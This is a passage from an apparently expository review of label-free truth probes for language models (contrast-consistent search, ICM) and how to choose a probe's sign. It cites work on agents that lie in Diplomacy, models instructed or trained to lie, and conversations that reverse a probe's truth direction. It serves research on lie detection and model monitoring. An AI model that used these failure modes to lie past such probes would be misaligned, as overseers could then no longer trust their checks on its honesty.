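of the questions. Since q is above 0.5, the agreement is above one half exactly when a is. The model's answers can be much worse than the probe's and still give the right sign, as long as more than half are correct.

A model's own answers can be poor, as Burns and colleagues found with a version of DeBERTa that had only learned to fill in missing words. They put the answer in the middle of each prompt about a product review, where the outputs at the end of the text shouldn't be informative. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, while the best they could get from the outputs was 71.6%. The formula predicts that the two agree on about 69% of questions, which is easy to distinguish from 50% with a hundred unlabelled questions. For GPT-J, where prompting averaged 56.0% and CCS 61.7%, the predicted agreement is only 51.4%, so it would take about 3,400 questions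 to bring the risk of a wrong sign down to 5%.

Burns and colleagues put false statements before each question to mislead UnifiedQA. On average, these would not have changed the sign, since prompting accuracy was still 70.9% and the predicted agreement only fell from about 70% to 64%.

The method fails when the model's answers are mostly false. With 30% of them correct and a 71% accurate probe, the two agree on about 42% of the questions, and the researcher reverses a probe that was right. This is a serious limitation, because people want label-free probes for models whose answers they can't trust. Burns and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to lie in the negotiation game Diplomacy while still representing internally whether they are lying. If such an agent lied on most of the questions, matching the probe to its statements would turn a lie detector into a second liar. (A model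 told to answer everything in reverse would cause the same error without any intent to deceive.)

Answers that are no better than guessing are also a problem, because the formula then gives 50% and the choice of sign is random. Wen and colleagues found that pretrained Llama 3 models, prompted without examples, often did no better than chance on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, even with a highly optimised prompt.

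The conjunction test is also worth running because it doesn't use the model's answers. If the two methods give opposite signs, either most of the answers are false or the probe misclassifies compound sentences. The control pairs help to decide which. If the probe reliably places conjunctions of two statements from the same group in that group, it probably classifies compound sentences correctly, and false answers are the more likely explanation.

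### The ordinary meaning of "True" and "False"

Prompting methods have no sign ambiguity, because the words "True" and "False" fix the sign. Canavan and colleagues end a typical prompt with "I think this claim is" and subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". A high score means true because the model learned from ordinary text when people write "True". CCS is designed to remove this information through mean-centring.

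Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues that searches for labels a model can predict from one another, shows the words at work. An example in their appendix has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

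Claims 1 and 2 must get different labels, and so must claims 3 and 4, which leaves four ways to label the set. Two of these are mixed, for example calling both honesty and hacking tests harmless, and a model given one half of such a labelling would have trouble predicting the other half. The remaining two are exact opposites, and each follows a single rule. They are equally coherent, like the two poles of a CCS probe, but they can be told apart because the model gives "True" a higher probability than "False" after claims 2 and 4.

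On some tasks, ICM has a second cue. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, its consistency rule is that two different answers can't both be true. Both can be false, so swapping the labels changes the rule, much as it changes "and". For Alpaca, where each claim is that one reply is better than another, the rule requires only that a claim and its reverse get different labels, which still holds after a swap. ICM reached 68% there without anyone choosing the better of two signs, so the direction must have come from the words.

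The meanings of "True" and "False" also seem to be enough to correct a bad start. ICM begins with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight, and adds labels one at a time. Wen and colleagues tried starting with only wrong labels, using Llama 8B on TruthfulQA. Accuracy dropped only moderately. It should have ended far below 50% if the model had treated the two words as arbitrary marks, because the search would have extended the reversed labelling. The consistency rule may have helped, but removing it in a separate experiment on TruthfulQA made the results only moderately worse.

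A researcher could use ICM to label some of the questions, then choose the CCS sign that agrees with most of those labels. This is a more careful way of asking the model for its answers, so it still assumes that the model mostly writes "True" next to what its activations represent as true.

The words in a prompt can only pick out a concept that the model already associates with them. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better, without stating this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model had an axis running from bad poems to good ones, but it was different from the one the researchers wanted.

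## When a chosen sign becomes wrong

A sign that is right for one set of questions can be wrong for another set, or for the same questions later in a conversation. A probe can fail in two ways when the context changes. True and false answers can mix along its axis, so that its accuracy drops to about 50%. Or the axis can still separate the answers, but with the false ones now at the end labeled "true".

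Negating a reversed probe's weights and bias would make it right about those questions again, whereas a faded probe stays near 50% accuracy with either sign. A reversal shows up only if the sign stays fixed between tests.

Without labels, a reversal is the harder of the two to notice, because the consistency and confidence losses can stay low.

To see how the two failures are related, let d be the average activation of the true answers minus that of the false ones in a given context. The gap between the two groups along the probe is proportional to

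θ·d = |θ| |d| cos α,

where α is the angle between θ and d. The probe works when α is small, fades as α approaches 90° and reverses beyond that. If d turns gradually as the context changes, the probe fades before it reverses. It can also fade because d gets shorter, in which case there is no particular reason to expect a reversal next.

### Earlier evidence that context matters

In 2024, Schouten and colleagues showed that a probe's score for a sentence depends on the text before it. They put premises such as "Four children are playing in some water" before hypotheses such as "The children are wet", and measured how much each premise changed the score of its hypothesis.

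Much of this change is desirable. On a set of school science questions, one of their probes for Llama-2-7b gave hypotheses an average score of 0.50 without premises, 0.86 after supporting premises and 0.18 after contradicting ones.

But irrelevant text also changed the scores. When Schouten and colleagues trained probes on hypotheses alone, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often changed the score about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises present reduced this effect. For the science probe, unrelated premises had about two-thirds of the effect of the real ones. These shifts in individual scores don't show that the two poles traded places.

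### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report the clearest reversals in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Most of their experiments use Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct, which balanced the questions between "Yes" and "No". They checked the results by hand. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity, while topical questions covered the subject of a particular conversation.

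They completed every question with both answers and recorded the activation at the answer token, much as in contrast-consistent search. But their main probes were logistic regressions trained with labels, so the labels determined the sign. They fitted these probes to 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing.

Their margin score adds up, over all questions, the difference

φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer),

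where φ is the probe's raw score before the sigmoid. A question whose factual answer scores 2 and whose other answer scores −1 adds 3 to the margin. If the two answers trade places, it subtracts 3. A margin near zero therefore indicates fading, and a clearly negative one indicates a reversal.

In the simplest test, a short scripted exchange, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with wrong answers follow, including a claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. The gap between factual and non-factual answers to the test questions shrank after the announcement, and their order reversed after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Qwen3 14B, a model from a different developer, showed the same pattern with more noise.

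The model's own answers also changed. Its accuracy on general facts was 99.0% in an empty context and 11.8% on opposite day. The model could hardly get 88% of balanced questions wrong without using the facts. Comparing the probe with the model's answers can help to choose a sign, but it would not reveal this reversal, because both have reversed and still mostly agree.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model should give, which is normally the factual one. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, with labels based on which answers were factually correct. This trained the new probe to put factual answers at the same end whether or not it was opposite day, and they used it for the rest of their main experiments.

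### Conversations that reverse one topic

This stricter probe still reversed during two longer conversations. In one, which had been published, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both scripts as if Gemma had produced them, and tested the probe at different points in each.

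The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin for topical questions became negative. In the consciousness conversation, all the answers also drifted towards the non-factual end. Such a drift cancels out of the margin, since it lowers both scores for a question equally, so the negative margin still means that the answers had swapped sides. (The labels count it as factual for the model to deny having conscious experience, which is more debatable than the answers about chakras.)

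The accuracy of the model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Using an earlier layer would not have avoided the problem. The reversal was already present about a third of the way through the model, where factual and non-factual answers first became reliably separable.

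A wrong sign also affects interventions. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made "Yes" more likely when they added it to the model's activations just before an answer. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "No" more likely for questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, adding it still worked roughly as intended.

They interpret all this as role play, in which the activations reflect the part the model is playing at that moment and its underlying knowledge or beliefs need not have changed. The best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth with the speaker. Replaying someone else's script also had much the same effect as letting Gemma hold the conversation itself.

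Stories had much less influence than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma had somewhat more. The role-play reading would explain this, because a model can tell a story without speaking as one of its characters.

The evidence covers only a few conversations, since each one needs its own set of questions. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker changes and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly any, perhaps because small models use context less. Lampinen and colleagues also can't rule out that asking a question changes the role the model is playing. They read the activations after the answer, so they couldn't easily test whether these activations influence what the model says.

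### Contrast-consistent search in the same conversations

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the test with contrast-consistent search at the middle layer of Gemma. They trained 100 probes and kept the 70 that correctly classified at least 90% of the held-out generic questions when no conversation preceded them. This requirement also fixed the sign, because a probe with the wrong sign would have failed it. They probably oriented the probes before applying the requirement, because with random signs, the chance of 70 or more out of 100 having the right sign would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

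Since the sign came from a separate test, results below 50% after a conversation are real reversals. The 70 probes were usually better than chance on the topical questions in an empty context, but usually worse than chance after the conversations.

Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search also fell below chance on generic questions, which the supervised probes still classified well. Supervised probes trained without the opposite-day examples behaved much like those trained with them, so those examples don't seem to explain the difference. A probe from contrast-consistent search therefore seems more likely than a supervised one to reverse on all kinds of questions, at least in this model.

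### Where in the model the direction turns

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, tracked the direction from false to true across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured it once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to lie, keeping only the cases where the model followed the instruction. In the early layers where the direction first appears, the two measured directions are nearly parallel. From about layer 9 they diverge, becoming perpendicular and finally almost opposite.

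A probe whose sign came from honest examples would therefore have the right sign for lies at an early layer, weaken at a middle layer and reverse near the end. Yang and colleagues found the same rotation with 156 differently worded instructions to lie, and also when the model was told to agree with a user's false opinion. The conversations with Gemma show that the sign isn't always reliable at earlier layers. The experiments differ in both the model and the kind of context, so they don't show which difference explains the disagreement.

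Retraining a probe can also reverse its direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares 14 versions of an instruction to deceive a rival in a simple game about a secret bit. When a new probe was trained for each version, using only the honest replies to an ally, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe used for all versions ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. On the version where the new probe scored 0.080, the frozen one scored 0.986. The same activations can therefore suggest a reversal or no reversal, depending on the probe.

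A frozen probe can do worse than a new one. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe frozen from the game that stated the bit outright fell to 0.282, while a new probe reached 1.000.

Negating a probe can be the wrong repair even when its sign has genuinely reversed. In a version of Gemma 2 trained to lie to rivals, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Negating it would rank the rival trials almost perfectly but ruin its answers on ally trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same rival trials, so the information could be recovered for both kinds, but along a different axis. This second probe had more training data, and because the prompt stated the bit, it may simply have detected a stored copy.

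Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions also depend on the type of task, and that a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct can change them. A sign chosen with one prompt template therefore needs to be checked again when the template changes.

### Negated sentences

Adding "not" to a statement can reverse which end of a probe means true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how LLaMA-2-13B represents statements about which country a city is in, with and without "not". The directions from false to true for the two kinds of statement were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later layers, and aligned in layers after that.

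They suggest that a model may represent how closely two things are associated before it represents truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both the true statement "Beijing is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China". A probe that tracks this association therefore needs one sign for affirmative statements and the opposite sign for negated ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that a classifier trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Schouten and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann saw the same problem with contrast-consistent search, even when the training data included negated statements.

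Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement by

μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average for its topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points towards the true statements in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only when the statements are affirmative. When they are negated, it points towards the false ones.

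Half the difference between true and false statements is then t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. Suppose a probe trained on affirmative statements points exactly along t_G + t_P. The gap it finds between true and false negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe's scores reverse on negated statements, so no single sign works for both affirmative and negated statements. If t_G is longer, the same sign works for both, but the gap between true and false is smaller for negated statements.

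Bürger and colleagues measured an AUROC near one for t_P on affirmative statements and near zero on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. The direction they learned from affirmative statements alone was a mixture of t_G and t_P, and it mostly failed to separate true negated statements from false ones. t_G separated true from false well for both kinds, with an AUROC of 0.98 in LLaMA3-8B, but they needed labelled statements of both kinds to find it. Anyone who chooses a sign with a few labels should therefore include some negated statements and count them separately.

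### Polarity-aware contrast-consistent search

Sadiekh and colleagues developed two measures of whether a probe responds sensibly when a statement changes to its opposite. Each of their examples pairs a safe statement ("Women excel in leadership roles") with a harmful one ("Women are not suited for leadership roles"). They add "Yes" or "No" to each statement, giving four texts. The probe's outputs are s₊ and s₋ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ for the harmful one.

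The contradiction index is

CI = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋.

It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both, and close to zero when it clearly accepts one and rejects the other. Polar consistency is

PC = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] × sign(s₊ − h₊) × sign(h₋ − s₋).

The squared part is small when accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other. The two signs show which statement the probe prefers, first according to the "Yes" texts and then according to the "No" texts. If these disagree, PC is negative. Sadiekh and colleagues compute both measures at every layer, and call a layer inverted if its PC is negative. Three of their worked examples show the range:

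| Example | s₊ | h₊ | s₋ | h₋ | CI | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Inverted | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.21 |

"Inverted" here does not mean that the whole probe has the wrong sign. Flipping every output in the first row gives 0.08, 0.89, 0.92 and 0.11. The probe now accepts the harmful statement, but PC and CI are unchanged. This complement flip never changes PC, and it leaves CI unchanged whenever the four outputs add up to two. Neither measure can therefore show whether a layer that seems to accept harmful statements really does, or whether its probe just has the wrong sign.

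The two measures are more useful for finding a sign that reverses between a statement and its negation. Such a probe accepts both or rejects both, which raises the contradiction index (CI). Polar consistency (PC) is less reliable here because it can't be negative when the outputs for "Yes" and "No" add up to exactly one, as the consistency loss encourages. Both signs in the formula are then the same, and PC reduces to (s₊ + h₊ − 1)². A probe that gives 0.90 to the safe statement and 0.95 to the harmful one then has a PC of 0.72, so it doesn't count as inverted, but its CI of 0.86 shows the contradiction.

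Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.27 and CI by 0.32 on average, so both measures respond to negation. At layers of these models where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, the median CI was still 0.41, which is closer to the 0.5 of a probe that is always undecided than to the 0.17 in the first row.

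### Anchor questions

Lampinen and colleagues used generic questions for comparison, but researchers could also use similar questions to detect when a chosen sign has become wrong. They can keep a set of anchor questions with known answers, test the probe on them in each new context, and check whether factual answers still score higher than non-factual ones. The questions should not come from the probe's training data. Half should have the answer "Yes" and half "No", and some should contain a negation.

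The researcher first freezes the probe and its sign, then measures the margin of the anchors in an empty context. For each new context, they append each question and answer to its own copy of the conversation and read the activation. The separate copies keep the anchors from influencing each other, and leave the real conversation unchanged for the user.

If the ratio of the margin to its starting value is near one, the sign still holds for the anchors. A ratio near zero means the probe has faded, and a clearly negative ratio means it has reversed. A few extreme scores can dominate the sum, so it helps to also count the anchors whose factual answer scores higher. With 20 anchors, a probe that is 95% accurate gets at least 16 right more than 99% of the time, while random guessing does so about 0.6% of the time. These figures assume independent errors, so they are only a rough guide.

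Balancing the anchors between correct answers of "Yes" and "No" protects the average margin from a common disturbance, a shift in the scores of all "Yes" texts. Suppose each question normally adds 3 to the margin, and a new context raises the score of every "Yes" text by 5. Questions whose correct answer is "Yes" now add 8 and the others add −2. The average is still 3, but half of the anchors come out wrong. A researcher who looked only at the count of correct anchors would conclude that the probe had weakened. Subtracting new averages for the "Yes" and "No" texts in that context would restore the count.

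If the margin turns negative, the safest response is to stop using the probe in that context. Flipping its sign is reasonable only if all the anchor groups have reversed. If only the negated sentences or a single topic have reversed, flipping the sign would correct the answers to those questions but make the others wrong.

Generic anchors can also stay correct after the answers that matter have reversed. For example, an alarm based on basic science questions would not have gone off after the chakras conversation.

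The two margins can move in opposite directions. Lampinen and colleagues extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the chatbot criticises its earlier replies. This brought the topical margin part of the way back towards its original value but made the generic margin worse.

Anchors about the topic of the conversation are therefore more informative, but someone has to know the answers. That is possible for chakras and other subjects with settled facts. Where nobody knows the answers, the only available anchors are on related questions, and the sign may be right for those but wrong for the question being asked.

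## What the choice of sign assumes about truth

Choosing a sign only makes sense if one end of the axis means true. Farquhar and colleagues call this step "truth-disambiguation". The name fits only if training has already found truth and the only open question is which end means true. They spend most of their paper arguing that training often finds something else. They prove that the loss leaves far more than the sign undetermined, and they give examples of probes that choosing a sign cannot fix.

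### Any set of answers at the same loss

Burns and colleagues justified their method by saying that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues shows that the loss can't supply this selectivity. Suppose a rule assigns "Yes" or "No" to each question arbitrarily, such as "Yes" if the question starts with a vowel and "No" otherwise. A probe could output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the rule assigns "Yes", and the reverse when it assigns "No". The two outputs would always add up to 1, and one of them would always be 0, so both penalties would be zero. A real probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, but it can get arbitrarily close.

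The second theorem applies to any probe, including an imperfect one, and any list of answers. For each question where the probe's answer differs from the list, the proof replaces each of the probe's two outputs with one minus that output. The new probe gives the answers on the list and, by the lemma about reversing chosen questions, has the same symmetrised loss as the original.

The published loss offers no protection either, since the same construction works with pair exchanges in place of flips.

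With N questions, there are 2ᴺ ways to choose which answers to reverse, including reversing none. The complement flip, which reverses every answer, is one of them. Learning the right sign therefore halves the number of equally good answer lists. For the 600 training questions that Burns and colleagues took from most of their datasets, it reduces 2⁶⁰⁰ possibilities to 2⁵⁹⁹.

The loss alone cannot determine which probe training finds. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems prove only that these probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may never find them.

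### What the linear form and prominence contribute

Requiring the probe to be linear rules out little when there are few questions. Mean-centring makes the raw scores of the x+ texts sum to zero, and does the same for the x− texts. If the activations are otherwise linearly independent, which requires at least 2N − 2 dimensions for N questions, a linear probe can give the texts any raw scores that meet these two constraints. It can then produce every list of answers except all "Yes" and all "No", with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. For 600 questions with one phrasing each, the minimum is 1,198 dimensions, and Llama-2-7b has 4,096.

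More questions, or several phrasings of each, tighten the restriction. A linear probe can fit an arbitrary list of answers to its training questions, but it will then usually give near-random answers to other questions. A probe that detects a feature the model computes for every text will also work on new questions. The probe could still detect any of the features that the model computes, and truth is at best one of them.

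Which of these features training finds depends mostly on how prominent each one is. If the activations vary a lot along a feature's direction, small weights are enough to make the probe confident. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it tends to reach a prominent feature first. Farquhar and colleagues say the result depends on inductive biases, meaning the tendencies that come from the prompt, the optimiser and the model. They know of no robust argument that these biases favour knowledge.

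They also compared the answers of contrast-consistent search with those of the first principal component, which ignores consistency. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. We would expect this if prominence mostly determines both axes.

### Probes that followed an inserted word or opinion

With ordinary prompts, the label-free methods classified film reviews well. When the prompts ended in "Banana" or "Shed" at random, their accuracy fell to 50%, and reversing the sign would leave it at 50%.

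Both texts of a pair end in the same random word, so it may seem odd that this word can separate them. A probe that simply gave a high value to "Banana" would give it to both texts and have a high loss. But the model may also represent the combination of the two final words:

| | … Banana | … Shed |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | high | low |
| "negative" | low | high |

A probe that reads this combination is perfectly consistent, and p̃ is high for every "Banana" question and low for every "Shed" question. Mean-centring doesn't remove the combination, because it is high for half of the "positive" texts and low for the other half, and likewise for the "negative" texts. Truth has the same structure, since "positive" is true after a favourable review and false after an unfavourable one. Mean-centring therefore can't remove the random word's effect on the pair without also removing truth.

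Results varied between models and datasets. On a task about the topics of short texts, contrast-consistent search on Chinchilla sometimes found the topic and sometimes the random word. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, was more resistant to the random word. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the right answers were available in the activations even when the label-free methods missed them.

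A second experiment used more realistic text. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review, stated that Alice thought it was positive or negative, and asked for an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues chose Alice's verdict at random. All the label-free methods predicted her verdict very well and the review's own sentiment poorly. The results no longer split into two groups by starting point, as they had with the random words. For T5-FLAN-XXL, the result was equally clear only when the prompt emphatically repeated Alice's view several times.

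One end of this axis means that Alice thinks the review is positive, and the other that she thinks it is negative. Her verdicts were random, so either sign is correct for about half of the reviews. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe could instead be detecting whether Alice's verdict and the final answer use the same word, "positive" or "negative", rather than what Alice thinks.

### Why easy questions cannot separate truth from belief

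A researcher who has labels can at least see that something is wrong when accuracy is 50%. The labels can't reveal the problem if the axis tracks something that agrees with truth on all the labelled questions. Human belief is the most important case, because people supply the labels.

Suppose that people answer the first three questions below correctly and the last three wrongly. The last three stand in for questions on which nobody knows better. (Real labellers could look these up.)

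| Question | True answer | What people believe |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | No |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Yes |
| Are bats blind? | No | Yes |
| Can a goldfish remember something for a week? | Yes | No |
| Does sugar make children hyperactive? | No | Yes |

A trained probe might track either column, in either orientation, which makes four candidates. The three easy labels rule out the two reversed candidates, so they fix the sign correctly whichever column the probe tracks. They give no evidence about which column that is, because the remaining two candidates give the same answer to every easy question. A researcher who initially thinks the columns equally likely should still think so even after three thousand easy labels.

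Adding the hard questions with human labels makes the problem worse. The belief probe then matches all six labels, while the truth probe matches only three and looks no better than guessing. With two easy questions and three hard ones, the truth probe would mismatch three of the five labels, and the researcher would reverse its sign.

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues nearly matches this table. The task was to choose the right topic for a short text, and half of the texts were about companies. In the prompt, Alice chose the correct topic except when the text was about a company, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. The prompt ended with a new text that Alice had not yet classified. Her answer and the correct answer differ only when the text is about a company.

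Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign using only those other topics, because a probe that tracked Alice perfectly would be right on half of the data and wrong on the other half. Its overall accuracy therefore could not be used to choose its sign. With signs chosen this way, almost half of the 50 probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on everything else. Their signs were correct, and the questions used to choose them could not have revealed the problem.

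The other label-free methods and the probes for T5-FLAN-XXL kept high accuracy on companies. Prominence determines the outcome in these cases too, and a small change to the model or method can change the outcome.

Labels on known misconceptions can separate truth from popular belief. If the researcher looks up the answer about bats, the belief probe gets it wrong. But no current label can separate truth from what the best-informed people believe, because those beliefs agree with every label that anyone can now supply. Only later labels could do so, such as answers to questions that were open when the model's training data ended and that researchers have since settled. These would help only if the model had already worked out the answers.

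There may also be many such viewpoints. Farquhar and colleagues argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions, helps a model predict text from the internet. They therefore disagree with a hopeful reply, which they attribute to Burns, that a model will have only a few truth-like features and that researchers can list them and pick out the model's own knowledge.

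Choosing among many viewpoints takes little more information than choosing among a few. Picking one axis out of K takes log₂K bits, so even 1,024 candidates need only ten bits in addition to the sign. The difficulty is getting those bits from questions on which the candidates disagree, since even a thousand labels on easy questions, where they all agree, don't help distinguish them.

Confidence might sometimes distinguish an axis for truth from an axis for human belief. On a question that people have no opinion about, the belief axis should give middling scores, while the truth axis could still give extreme ones. This test fails for the last three questions in the table, where people are confident and wrong.

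### The coherent but mistaken believer

The conjunction test uses no human labels, so human error can't bias it directly. But it has the same weakness, because someone can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a person could be wrong about every simple statement in a dataset but reason correctly from those beliefs.

Write t(A) for the actual truth value of a statement, 1 for true and 0 for false, and v(A) for what the person believes. Being wrong about every simple statement means that v(A) = 1 − t(A). Being coherent means, among other things, that v(A and B) = v(A) v(B). The person's verdict on a conjunction then differs from the truth by

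v(A and B) − t(A and B) = (1 − t(A))(1 − t(B)) − t(A) t(B) = 1 − t(A) − t(B).

This is zero exactly when one of the two statements is true and the other false. So the person is right about every mixed conjunction, the kind the test uses to choose the sign. They are also right that "A and not A" is false, whatever A is. A coherent person can't be wrong about every compound sentence, but they can be wrong about every simple one if the simple ones are logically independent.

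Suppose a probe tracks this person's beliefs. It puts "Cats are mammals" in group 1, with everything the person rejects, and "22+59=237" in group 2. The person also rejects "Cats are mammals and 22+59=237", so the conjunction lands in group 1. The test therefore labels group 1 false and group 2 true. With these labels, the probe gets every simple question wrong, even though the test worked as intended and identified group 2 as the statements the person accepts.

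Easy labels would have given the opposite sign from the conjunctions here, and the conflict would have alerted the researcher. A more realistic believer is right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones. If a probe tracks that person's beliefs, the labels and the conjunctions give the same sign, but their agreement doesn't show whether the probe's answers to the hard questions are true.

Logical links between the questions limit how wrong a coherent believer can be. On a multiple-choice question with four options, exactly one of them right, someone who was wrong about all four claims of the form "This option is right" would accept three options at once, which is incoherent. Someone who picks one wrong option is wrong about only two of the claims. But for N independent statements, all 2ᴺ ways of believing or rejecting them are coherent, and each has a matching set of verdicts on the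 compound sentences. The test can therefore reject an inverted probe without showing which of the 2ᴺ sets of beliefs describes the world.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the same of future methods with more consistency conditions. Such methods should avoid the most trivial distractions, like "Banana" and "Shed", but a model's representation of another person's beliefs would satisfy most of the conditions that its own knowledge satisfies.

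### The case for a single bit

None of this matters if the axis represents truth for easy and hard questions alike. In that case, a person only has to supply one correct bit. Someone could check which end "Cats are mammals" falls on, then use the same probe on a thousand questions that nobody can answer. "Unsupervised up to one bit" would then be a fair description of the method.

The small number of bits also protects against human error, since wrong labels matter only if they change the majority on the easy questions. People can be wrong about physics, medicine and history and still choose the same probe that perfect labels would, as long as they are right about easy questions, such as those about cats.

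Burns and colleagues offer some evidence that truth is easy to find and not just a by-product of what a model says. Contrast-consistent search sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although this varied a lot between datasets. For two of the six models, it was more accurate with activations from the middle of the network than from the end, closer to the output. The absurd answers before each question lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5% with activations from UnifiedQA's decoder (the half that produces the output), but did no harm with activations from its encoder (the half that reads the text).

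Results with Internal Coherence Maximization suggest the same. Wen, Ankner and colleagues report in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that the method is competitive with training on human labels on TruthfulQA, where a method that only followed popular belief should do badly. However, well-informed people know the correct answers to these questions, so the result doesn't show whether the method tracks truth or informed opinion. The method also relies on the words "True" and "False" rather than on an axis.

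The argument for a single bit assumes that the axis means the same thing on hard questions as on easy ones. The bit provides no evidence for this assumption, since it only selects which end of the axis means true. Even before that, as Burns and colleagues note, the model must be able to evaluate whether a text is true and must actually do so while reading it. If the model is wrong about a question, even an axis that tracks its beliefs perfectly will give the wrong answer.

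### Whether the axis keeps its meaning on hard questions

Mallen and colleagues tested the premise most directly, using their models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. They trained probes and chose their signs on Alice's easy questions, then tested them on Bob's hard questions. The scores below rescale each probe's average AUROC so that 0 corresponds to 0.53, the result for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and 1 corresponds to 0.87, the result in Alice's contexts for a probe trained on correct answers.

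| Probe | Training questions | Labels that set the sign | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | Alice, easy | 0.75 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice, easy | Alice, easy | 0.54 |
| First principal component | Alice, easy | Alice, easy | 0.54 |
| Contrast-consistent search | all | correct answers | 0.15 |
| First principal component | all | correct answers | 0.36 |

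The second row supports the single-bit argument. A sign chosen using easy questions with trustworthy answers still gave an AUROC of roughly 0.71 on hard questions where the model's answers were wrong. That is far from reliable, but clearly better than chance.

Mallen and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search probes rarely switched from the truth to Bob's answers. A probe that did well on Alice's easy questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones, and this relationship was much looser for supervised probes. However, few of the contrast-consistent search probes did well on the easy questions.

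In the fourth row, the probe was trained on all the questions, including the hard ones, which is the intended use of a label-free method. It recovered only 0.15 of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.58. The sign couldn't be the source of error, because the correct answers set it. The information was available, since a supervised probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts recovered 0.98, but the label-free training found a worse axis.

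The wording of the questions also affected the axis. On Mistral 7B, contrast-consistent search recovered 0.67 of the gap when every question followed the same template. With a mixture of ten or more templates, it recovered nothing (−0.01), while the supervised probe on contrast pairs only fell from 0.87 to 0.83. Putting each text inside a standard question about whether the statement was factually correct raised contrast-consistent search to 0.52.

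These tests are artificial. The researchers deliberately trained Bob's errors into the models, and "hard" questions were ones such as additions with larger numbers or questions about smaller cities, whose answers were still easy to look up. No one can currently measure whether an axis would keep its meaning on questions beyond all human knowledge. The conversations in which Gemma's activations for true and false answers swapped positions also count against the premise, even though those questions had known answers.

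Canavan and colleagues provide more recent evidence against it. Their label-free probes already had the better sign, so any remaining failure comes from the axis. On political statements, most methods followed political leaning. The researchers also asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit. For every technique except one prompting method, the labels matched whether a comment was toxic about as well as whether it was explicit, or better. When the question was about toxicity instead, the techniques did well. They seem to have found the more prominent feature in both cases, and it was the right one only when the question was about toxicity.

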